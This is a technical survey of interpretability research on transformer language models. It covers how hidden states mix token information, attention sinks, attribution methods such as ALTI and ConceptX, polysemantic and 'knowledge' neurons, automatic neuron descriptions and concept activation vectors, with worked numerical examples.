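Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, made the first gradient-based measurement of this mixing. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, treats a hidden state as the output to explain. If eⱼ is the state at position j after some layer and xᵢ is the input embedding at position i, the contribution of token i to that state is

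cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The derivative is a table of numbers, because each coordinate of the state can depend on each coordinate of the embedding. The double bars denote the size of that table as a single number, and dividing each token's size by the total gives its share. If three tokens have derivatives of size 2, 5 and 3, they contribute 20%, 50% and 30%.

Brunner and colleagues applied this to BERT-base without fine-tuning it. The inputs were 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase dataset, averaging 58 tokens per pair.

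| Layer | Median contribution of a token to its own hidden state | Tokens outweighed by another token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After a single layer, a typical hidden state's own word accounts for less than a third of its sensitivity to the input. But even a 10.7% share is about six times an equal share among 58 tokens, so most states still depend more on their own word than on any other word.

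One of the sentences was "He said the foodservice pie business doesn't fit the company's long-term growth strategy", paired with a near-copy. In the early layers, the hidden state at "fit" drew mostly on neighbouring words. Towards the last layers, it drew on "strategy" and the "fit" in the second sentence. The hidden state at "he" drew mostly on "said". Hidden states at nouns and verbs generally kept more of the original word's contribution than those at determiners and prepositions.

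The formula behind these percentages measures only sensitivity, as a saliency map does. It also adds up the sizes of the tokens' effects separately, even if the effects cancel. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measures the combined vector that the context adds in an attention block, and finds that the context's share is considerably below one half. If two words push a coordinate by +3 and −3, their effects total 6 under Brunner and colleagues' approach and 0 under the combined measure. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. Modest mixing also accumulates across layers. If every layer preserved 80% of a word's share, only about 7% would remain after 12 layers.

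Attention weights can't establish whether a score at a token's position belongs to that word. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than an attention head's value vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. In the simplest case, two positions have identical value vectors, so moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output.

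### Identifiable words in mixed states

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether they could still tell which word a hidden state belonged to. They trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings, then picked the token in the same text whose embedding was closest to the map's output. In the last layer, this picked the right token 93% of the time, even though 30% of tokens were no longer the main contributor to their own state.

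A word can be identifiable from the hidden state at its position even if it contributes little to that state, as long as its contribution has its own directions there. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and hidden states have four. The word's own embedding is (3, −1), another word's is (2, 4), and the hidden state is (0.3, −0.1, 1.8, 3.6). The first two coordinates are 0.1 times the word's own embedding and the last two are 0.9 times the other word's, so the word contributes only 10%. But multiplying the first two coordinates by 10 recovers its embedding exactly.

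*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a much stronger result for decoder models, the kind that generate text. For almost all parameter settings, two different prompts never produce exactly the same final hidden state at the last token, so that state identifies every token in the prompt. But the tokens in a 1,000-token prompt can't all be the main contributor to the state, so identifying a word from a state is no evidence that the word dominates it.

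The theorem guarantees only that the states differ, possibly by very little. Recovering the text is easier with the states at every position, because one can then work out the tokens in turn. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, did this with GPT-2's last layer and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most of their failures involved common function words.

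### Words that disappear and words that merge

Tokenisers also complicate the heatmap, because the pieces they produce often mean nothing. Llama-2-7B's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the current and preceding tokens from a hidden state. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars". Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the information should still be there in principle, but a linear classifier could no longer extract it reliably.

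In many cases, the hidden state at a word's last piece represents the whole word instead of that piece alone. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state at the last piece of a word and inserted it into a prompt that asked Llama-2-7B to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word in 64% of cases. For 23% of multi-token words, this failed at every layer. A bright cell above "astern" may therefore represent "northeastern", and dark cells above the earlier pieces don't mean that those pieces were unimportant.

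A decoder's hidden state is used both to predict the next token and to store context for later positions. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained models that use separate sets of weights for these two jobs. The part that stores context kept information about the previous token through its final layer, while the part that predicts lost it in the later layers. In an ordinary transformer, one state does both jobs, and a heatmap doesn't show which job a score reflects.

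### Punctuation and attention sinks

Hidden states at some positions hold a lot of information about the preceding text, even though the tokens there mean little on their own. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's hidden states. In the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined, the text was easiest to reconstruct from determiners and punctuation and hardest from nouns. A high score at a comma's position may therefore reflect the clause before it.

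They also found that deleting such tokens hurts performance. On a test of academic knowledge, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.5% without common function words, and to 40.3% when GPT-4o deleted only the words and punctuation it classified as safe to remove. This is weaker evidence about where the model stores context, because deleting words also makes the text unlike the model's training data.

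Setting hidden states to zero is a more direct test. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on models fine-tuned on short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" In GPT-2, the states at full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in 5 of 12 layers. The same was true in only 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in none in Gemma. Part of the GPT-2 result may reflect the prompt's format, because the model makes its prediction at the final question mark. Since the results differ between models, an analyst can't assume that punctuation plays the same role in every model.

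The first token is an extreme case. Many attention heads put most of their weight on it, whatever the token is, which makes its position an "attention sink". *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B model give it an average weight of at least 0.8. In decoders, the first token can't read from any other position, so its state contains no context. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on what the text means.

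Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit mixing. In one Gemma 7B head, the value vector at the first position was very small, so the head added almost nothing when it attended there. They also changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the states at other positions. The effect spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

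An attention sink can be very important to a model without contributing a word's meaning. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the special token always first, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when they removed it at test time. Ablating a sink could therefore give it a very large score. But its score would be exactly zero if the baseline came from another prompt that starts with the same token, because the sink's state is identical in both prompts.

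Other positions can act as sinks too. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks that arise in the middle layers, based on experiments across 11 model families. Sinks may also carry content. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that, in models that process images and text, the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

### Tracing a score back to the input

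One remedy is to redistribute each hidden state's score among the input tokens. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) does this with a method called ALTI-Logit. The method estimates what proportion of each state comes from each input token, then divides the state's effect on the logit in those proportions. If a state above "in" adds 4 to the logit of "Paris", and 50% of the state comes from "Tower", 30% from "Eiffel" and 20% from "in", those words receive scores of 2, 1.2 and 0.8.

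The proportions come from ALTI, a gradient-free method from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022). At each layer, ALTI compares the vector each token contributes with the resulting state and gives larger shares to tokens whose vectors are closer to that state. It then multiplies the layers' tables of shares together. The weak point is the assumption that a state's effect divides in the same proportions as its contents, since a later head might use only the 20% that came from "in".

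An analyst can also skip the hidden states and calculate gradients with respect to the input embeddings, before attention has mixed information between tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of such methods for language models. In faithfulness tests that removed tokens, two of these methods significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Scores on the inputs belong to particular tokens, but they don't show at which layer or position the model used the information.

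### What the right tokens leave undecided

Suppose a model labels the sentence about the pie business as bad news, and a perfectly accurate heatmap over the input highlights "fit", "growth" and "foodservice". We would know which tokens affected the label, but several questions about concepts would remain unanswered.

"Fit" can refer to suitability, the size of a garment or good health, but the heatmap has only one score for the word. Researchers have tried to separate such senses by clustering hidden states. The idea that the business is unsuitable depends on both "doesn't" and "fit", so it belongs to neither word alone. The business concept "long-term growth strategy" is also spread over several tokens. Even a single word can be split, as when BERT's tokeniser divides "foodservice" into "foods", "er", "vic" and "e". Adding up the pieces' scores gives a total for the word, but doesn't show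 whether the model used the idea of catering or only responded to a term common in business news.

The score also leaves out the word's role in the sentence. "The company doesn't fit the business's strategy" uses many of the same words, but now the company is what doesn't fit. This is a problem when analysts average scores over many prompts, because the fifth token may be the subject in one prompt and the verb in another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) handles this by marking spans of text with similar meanings across prompts and computing edge attribution scores for each span. Its circuits had a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than those from earlier methods, but the method needs predefined spans.

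Further experiments can distinguish between the possible concepts. If the model responds to unsuitability, changing "doesn't fit" to "fits" should change the label. If it responds to the general topic of corporate strategy, the label should stay the same. The analyst can use the heatmap to choose which words to change, but has to come up with the concepts to test.

### Scoring content words with ConceptX

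*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, which tries to get closer to concepts by scoring only words with substantial meaning. It perturbs the prompt and compares the model's responses. It doesn't use gradients or hidden states, so it also works on models whose internals are unavailable.

ConceptX first selects content words, such as nouns and verbs, and checks how many connections each has in ConceptNet, a database of relations between words. It then creates versions of the prompt that keep different subsets of these words. Depending on the variant, it either deletes the other content words or keeps the sentence grammatical by replacing them with antonyms or neutral alternatives. The model responds to each version, and a separate embedding model measures how similar each response is to a target, which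 can be the original response, a reference text or an aspect such as "harmful". A word's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent.

Amara and colleagues compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP, which also perturbs the prompt but scores every token. They wrote 240 instructions likely to elicit gender stereotypes, each ending in "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over 50% of cases in all three models they tested, while TokenSHAP did so in under 10%.

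The comparison favours ConceptX somewhat, because it has fewer words to rank. In a prompt with 20 tokens and 8 content words, a random ranking would put the gender word in the top two 10% of the time if it ranked all the tokens, and 25% of the time if it ranked only the content words. The variant that uses "woman" or "man" as its target also gets a strong hint. Still, these advantages probably don't account for the whole gap.

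The results were more mixed when Amara and colleagues used the scores to edit text. They removed the highest-scoring word from film reviews and measured how much the predicted probability of the original sentiment changed. For Mistral-7B, the change was 0.253 with the best version of ConceptX and 0.236 with TokenSHAP. For Gemma-3-4B, TokenSHAP produced the larger change, 0.333 against 0.297. Amara and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's reliance on words such as "not" and "without", which ConceptX ignores. When they asked GPT-4o mini to name the most important word and removed that instead, the change was 0.417 for both models.

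ConceptX did better on prompts designed to make Mistral-7B produce harmful answers. Removing its top-scoring word reduced the success rate of these attacks from 46.3% to 24.2%, compared with 31.2% for TokenSHAP and 38.3% for a random word. Removing the word that GPT-4o mini chose reduced it to 23.3%.

A "concept" in ConceptX is still a single word in the prompt. In the sentence about the pie business, ConceptX could score "fit" but not the negation that reverses its meaning. It would also score "growth" and "strategy" separately, and a high score for "fit" wouldn't show which sense of the word the model had used.

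## Does a high-scoring neuron stand for a concept?

A word's score can't show which sense of the word the model used. If the model represents the sense, it does so in its activations, so the obvious next step is to score individual neurons or hidden-state coordinates and ask what each high-scoring one means.

### Scores that change when the axes turn

Coordinate scores depend on the choice of axes. In the earlier example, the hidden state differed from its baseline by (1, 1) and the gradient was (1, −1), so the two coordinates had scores of 1 and −1. A 45-degree rotation made both scores 0 without changing the model's behaviour.

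After a rotation by an angle θ, the scores are cos 2θ and −cos 2θ. At 30 degrees they are 0.5 and −0.5. At 90 degrees they are −1 and 1, so the coordinate that seemed to raise the output now seems to lower it.

Patching has the same problem, so a better gradient method wouldn't help. If the output is linear, setting the first coordinate to its baseline lowers the output by 1 before the 45-degree rotation but doesn't change it after the rotation. Both results are correct, but they describe changes along different directions, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either direction.

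### Which axes the architecture fixes

Rotating the neurons inside an MLP block, by contrast, would change the model, because the block applies its activation function to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, to (0, −√2), ReLU gives (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0).

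In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes its axes special. MLP layers have one, while word embeddings and the residual stream do not. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues treat it as the minimum condition for asking what a neuron represents.

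An MLP block's activations, one per neuron, therefore have a privileged basis. They are easy to confuse with the block's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis because the block's second matrix has already mixed the activations together.

Training still makes some coordinates of the residual stream unusual. The suspected cause is Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the model's own axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before scaling them. Training with this variant removed nearly all of the extreme coordinates that ordinary transformers develop. *S2D* (2026) cites a similar result in which the extreme coordinates disappeared with no loss of performance, so the models evidently didn't need them.

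De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the hidden-state axes of 12 language models with randomly rotated ones. For each target, such as people's ratings of how strongly a word evokes sight or smell, they found the single coordinate of the hidden state that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on new words. They repeated the procedure after random rotations. The average correlation was higher with the model's own axes than with random ones, by 0.054 for the sensory ratings and 0.018 for grammatical correctness. For the coordinates of another language model, it was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones.

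These differences are small but consistent. The original axes did better in all 12 model-to-model comparisons, and in smaller models the advantage grew during training, from about 0.003 to 0.014. But a rotation that de Varda and colleagues fitted to the targets beat the original axes in every model and on every target, usually by a wide margin. A coordinate of a hidden state therefore carries slightly more recognisable information than a random direction, which is a poor basis for naming it after a concept.

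### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons in MLP blocks have fixed axes, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models, and they explain this with the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. (A feature here is roughly a property of the input that a large enough network would give its own neuron.)

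They demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, a network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The table shows the hidden state for each feature in an ideal pentagon.

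| Active feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read feature 2, the network takes the dot product of the state with (0.31, 0.95). The result is 1 if only feature 2 is active, 0.31 for feature 1 or 3, and −0.81 for feature 4 or 5. After subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU, the result is positive only for feature 2. This fails when features 1 and 3 are active together, since their dot products add up to 0.62, but that seldom happens if both are rare.

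Suppose that feature 2 is active and the output depends only on it. Input-times-gradient then gives the two coordinates scores of 0.10 and 0.90. The second coordinate also responds to features 3, 4 and 5, so labelling it "feature 2" would be wrong for most other inputs, even though its score is correct for this one.

Higher-dimensional spaces have far more room for superposition. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks. Superposition may also not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that they can arise incidentally, even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own. If so, neurons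 in larger models won't necessarily be less polysemantic.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

To find out what a neuron means, researchers usually look for a common theme in the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can mislead. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and recorded the final hidden state at the token that opens every input. They call this state's 768 coordinates neurons, but these are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

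The questions from the website Quora that most activated coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events and began with a date. In the sentences from novels that most activated it, characters took objects out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have had a clear and convincing interpretation.

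Coordinate 221 was not unusual. The coordinates that two annotators examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences.

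Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the farthest points in almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a theme. The four sources also occupy different regions, so the farthest cluster changes with the source. Random directions did as well as coordinates, as one would expect without a privileged basis.

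Some patterns carried over between sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a coordinate's value increased. They found such a trend in 27% of coordinate-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. About 6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in both sources, roughly twice as many as expected if the sources were unrelated. So a coordinate can have a weak general tendency that you can't see in its top ten sentences.

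### Knowledge neurons

The best-known attempt to attach meaning to neurons with gradient scores is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which concerns facts. The researchers gave BERT prompts with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ____". They scored each MLP neuron at the blank with IG-activations, using a baseline of zero, 20 steps and the probability of the right answer as the output.

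For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. Since a high-scoring neuron might reflect the wording rather than the fact, they narrowed these to neurons that most prompts for the same fact had in common. They adjusted the required share of prompts until the average fact had between two and five neurons. Across 27,738 facts, the average was 4.13 of the model's 36,864 neurons. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different kinds.

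Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone lowered it by only 1.5%. These results are better evidence for the scores than for the name "knowledge neurons". By completeness, a neuron's score equals the drop in this probability from setting that neuron to zero, so the experiment largely confirms the calculation.

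Other tests examine meaning more directly. The neurons averaged an activation of 0.485 on web sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on control sentences that mentioned only the first half. The neurons for Ireland's capital activated strongly on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and only weakly on one that called it an iconic destination.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons. But this edit writes the new answer into neurons that are already active on the prompt and influence the prediction, so it could work even if those neurons had never stored the old answer.

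In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They scored neurons for the choice of "this", "that", "these" or "those" in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be ungrammatical. The method identified the same neuron for every pairing of a plural noun with "these" or "those". It identified another neuron for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of the pairings with "that". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the supposed knowledge neurons and were about as easy to isolate.

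Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that were not used in the search. This is good evidence that the neuron stands for a concept close to "plural". However, zeroing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode patterns in how words occur together, which people can often interpret but which don't match grammatical or factual categories.

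They also point out that zeroing these neurons flipped at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices. They cite tests of facts in other models by Yao and colleagues, where edits with this method succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases. These results are weaker evidence about meaning, because other neurons may carry the same information, and a neuron can represent a concept without controlling the answer alone.

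A stronger objection comes from their tests of ROME, a related method that edits MLP weights. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when the sentence began with "Ottawa", it still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. A person who changed their mind about either fact would change both answers, so the edits had altered associations between particular words.

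Later studies have mostly moved away from the idea of a few neurons per fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) finds neurons that respond to a relation, such as a company's founder, rather than to a single fact. Disabling more of them damages more facts, so the information seems to be spread over many neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports that neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated facts because a model stores more facts than it has neurons. It also reports that the neurons attribution identifies have a limited effect on the model's answers.

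*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the method to the last MLP block of GPT-2 small on 20 prompts. Balogh had previously identified 27 neurons there with general roles, such as pushing the prediction towards common function words. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to this group, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of them were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whereas the top neurons should differ from prompt to prompt if they stored particular facts.

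Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. This is puzzling because zeroing any one neuron with a positive score should lower that probability. Either the neurons interact strongly or some of the scores were negative. The test covers one layer of one small model, and its result on overlap between facts is the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found in BERT, so Balogh draws no conclusion about what BERT's neurons do.

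### Small circuits of neurons

The best evidence in favour of neurons comes from a 2026 paper on neuron circuits by Arora and colleagues. They suspected that neurons were poorly regarded partly because earlier comparisons scored MLP outputs, which lack a privileged basis, instead of MLP activations. They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on subject-verb agreement, using phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has".

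For each of four sentence types, researchers scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects. They kept the top-scoring units, replaced the rest with their average activations, and measured the model's preference for the right verb form on 40 new pairs. With integrated gradients (IG) scores, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of MLP outputs. The same was true in two Gemma 2 models.

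IG still needed somewhat more neurons than features from sparse autoencoders, a learned alternative to the neuron basis. RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass, eliminated this difference. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position, but with RelP, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing only those removed nearly all of it. The neurons also did better than MLP outputs when the analysts had no matching singular or plural sentence and used zero as the baseline.

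A small circuit is easier to inspect, but its size doesn't establish that each neuron stands for a concept. To investigate this, Arora and colleagues used questions that need an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the instruction-tuned version of the model, 257 neurons passed their score threshold on this question. The researchers had already excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. From the rest, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

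They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. They also varied a single layer 23 neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 such questions. For most of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

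This is much better evidence of meaning than a score alone, because the labels predicted what kind of answer would replace the original one. But it is selective, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions, left out the other 234, and chose a separate steering factor for each group. A factor of −4 reverses an activation's sign and quadruples its size, which may put it far outside the neuron's normal range.

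### Where the descriptions came from

The descriptions came from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a Transluce project that used a language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, with opposite effects on the output, so each sign has its own description. The language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each sign. A second model, the simulator, used each candidate to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of a text. A candidate's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, and the highest-scoring candidate became the description.

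Choi and colleagues report that automatic descriptions of neurons match a human expert's on automated metrics. But these metrics test whether a description predicts when a neuron is active, not what the neuron does to the output. They can also favour descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" would wrongly predict activity in many places, but could still achieve a high correlation. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 check of an earlier set of automatic descriptions, in which even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

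The steering experiments tested the causal effects of groups of neurons, but they didn't test the individual descriptions. Some descriptions fit their group only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un". In the agreement task, Arora and colleagues read the examples for some of the top neurons themselves. They judged that a neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic description mentions words for qualities or categories.

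A neuron's strongest activations may also make it look easier to interpret than it is. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to interpret as learned features when the test used only their top activations. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the neurons were noticeably harder to interpret than the features, because their weaker activations fell into several clusters with different themes. An attribution score depends on the gradient as well as the activation, so a neuron can score high on a prompt where it is only moderately active and the description based on its strongest activations doesn't apply.

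Shabalin and Piotrowski also found concepts that neurons barely represent. They looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases and checked whether the text that most strongly activated each unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases when the units were learned features, and for almost none when they were neurons. The figure for neurons was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLP blocks into separate experts. Someone who examined only neurons could easily miss such narrow concepts, even if the model uses them.

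### Neurons for the last digit

Arora and colleagues' study of addition gives the clearest example of how different a neuron's role and its description can be. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for each digit. For example, given a random sum ending in 1 and a random sum with another ending, one neuron in layer 21 scored higher on the first 99.9% of the time, but its description is about the word "and" before items in a list.

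With so many neurons to search, some might fit a pattern by chance. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search for remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no special connection with decimal digits, no neuron did much better than guessing, so the results for the last digit are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The descriptions sometimes contain a hint of this role. The description of the neuron for sums ending in 7 is about years in texts on history and US presidents, and its examples end in 7. The description may be accurate for ordinary text while the last digit explains the neuron's part in addition. But nobody would have learned about the last digit from the description. Arora and colleagues found it because they had labelled every sum with the digit they were looking for.

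## Can people supply the concepts to be scored?

Labelling the examples first, as Arora and colleagues did with their sums, can serve as a general method. An analyst picks a concept, collects examples of it, finds the direction in a hidden layer that separates these examples from others, and takes the gradient along that direction. The score has a name from the start, but the direction may not match the concept it is named after.

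### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced this approach for image classifiers under the name testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It has four steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a set of random photos.
2. Run both sets through the network, save the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The unit vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped photos, is the concept activation vector.
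3. For each image of a class, such as zebras, compute the derivative of the class's logit F along v, which is S = ∇F(h) · v.
4. Report the share of images for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has two units. Activations average (4, 5) for striped photos and (1, 1) for random ones, and both groups spread equally in all directions. The boundary is then perpendicular to the difference, (3, 4), so v is the unit vector in that direction, (0.6, 0.8). Let the zebra logit be the product h₁h₂, whose gradient is (h₂, h₁). The table shows the result for four photos of zebras.

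| Activations | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| (−3, 2) | (2, −3) | −1.2 |

S is positive for three of the four photos, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Because S is a dot product, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes, unlike the scores of single coordinates.

The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. Dividing all four derivatives by 1,000 would still give 0.75, so a concept with negligible influence can have a perfect score of 1. Like a saliency score, S measures sensitivity rather than how much of the concept the image contains, so a zebra photo with barely visible stripes can have a large S.

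Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. Stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and the concept "female" for aprons, although the networks had not learned to label any of these concepts. Thirty photos per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered for the class "dumbbell". They also applied TCAV to a network that grades eye disease from photos of the retina. For the mildest grade, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more serious grade received a high score. The network often mistook that mild grade for the next one up, and the high score suggested a plausible reason for the error.

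They also built a test with a known answer by training four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varying how many of the captions were wrong. A network that relies on the captions should do badly on photos without them, so its accuracy on such photos indicates whether it learned to use the image or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the image, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the image rose too.

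Fifty people then looked at saliency maps for two of these networks, made with integrated gradients (IG) and one other method, and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence for naming the concepts in advance. But the experimenters had put both concepts into the data, and an analyst with an ordinary network doesn't have such a short list of candidates.

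### What the examples put into the direction

A concept activation vector represents whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be what the analyst intended. Kim and colleagues trained one on photos of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three most similar pictures were all pinstripes, probably because many of the CEOs wore suits or ties. A high score for "CEO" could therefore mean a network responds to formal clothing.

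Even two random sets of photos produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors per concept, each against a different set of random photos, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras. The test guards against chance results, but it can't detect a flaw that all the examples share, such as suits in the photos of CEOs. It can also reject a concept that matters, because a concept that strongly raises the logit for half of the images and strongly lowers it for the other half scores 0.5.

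When people define a concept by examples, the counterexamples matter as much as the examples. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) represents the concept "hate" by the average hidden state over 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments, without subtracting an average over other comments. It feeds this average into GPT-2 Large as if it were a token embedding, switches off neurons one at a time, and selects those that most change the probabilities of hate-related words. The average also contains everything that Wikipedia comments have in common, so some of the selected neurons may have more to do with Wikipedia comments in general than with hate.

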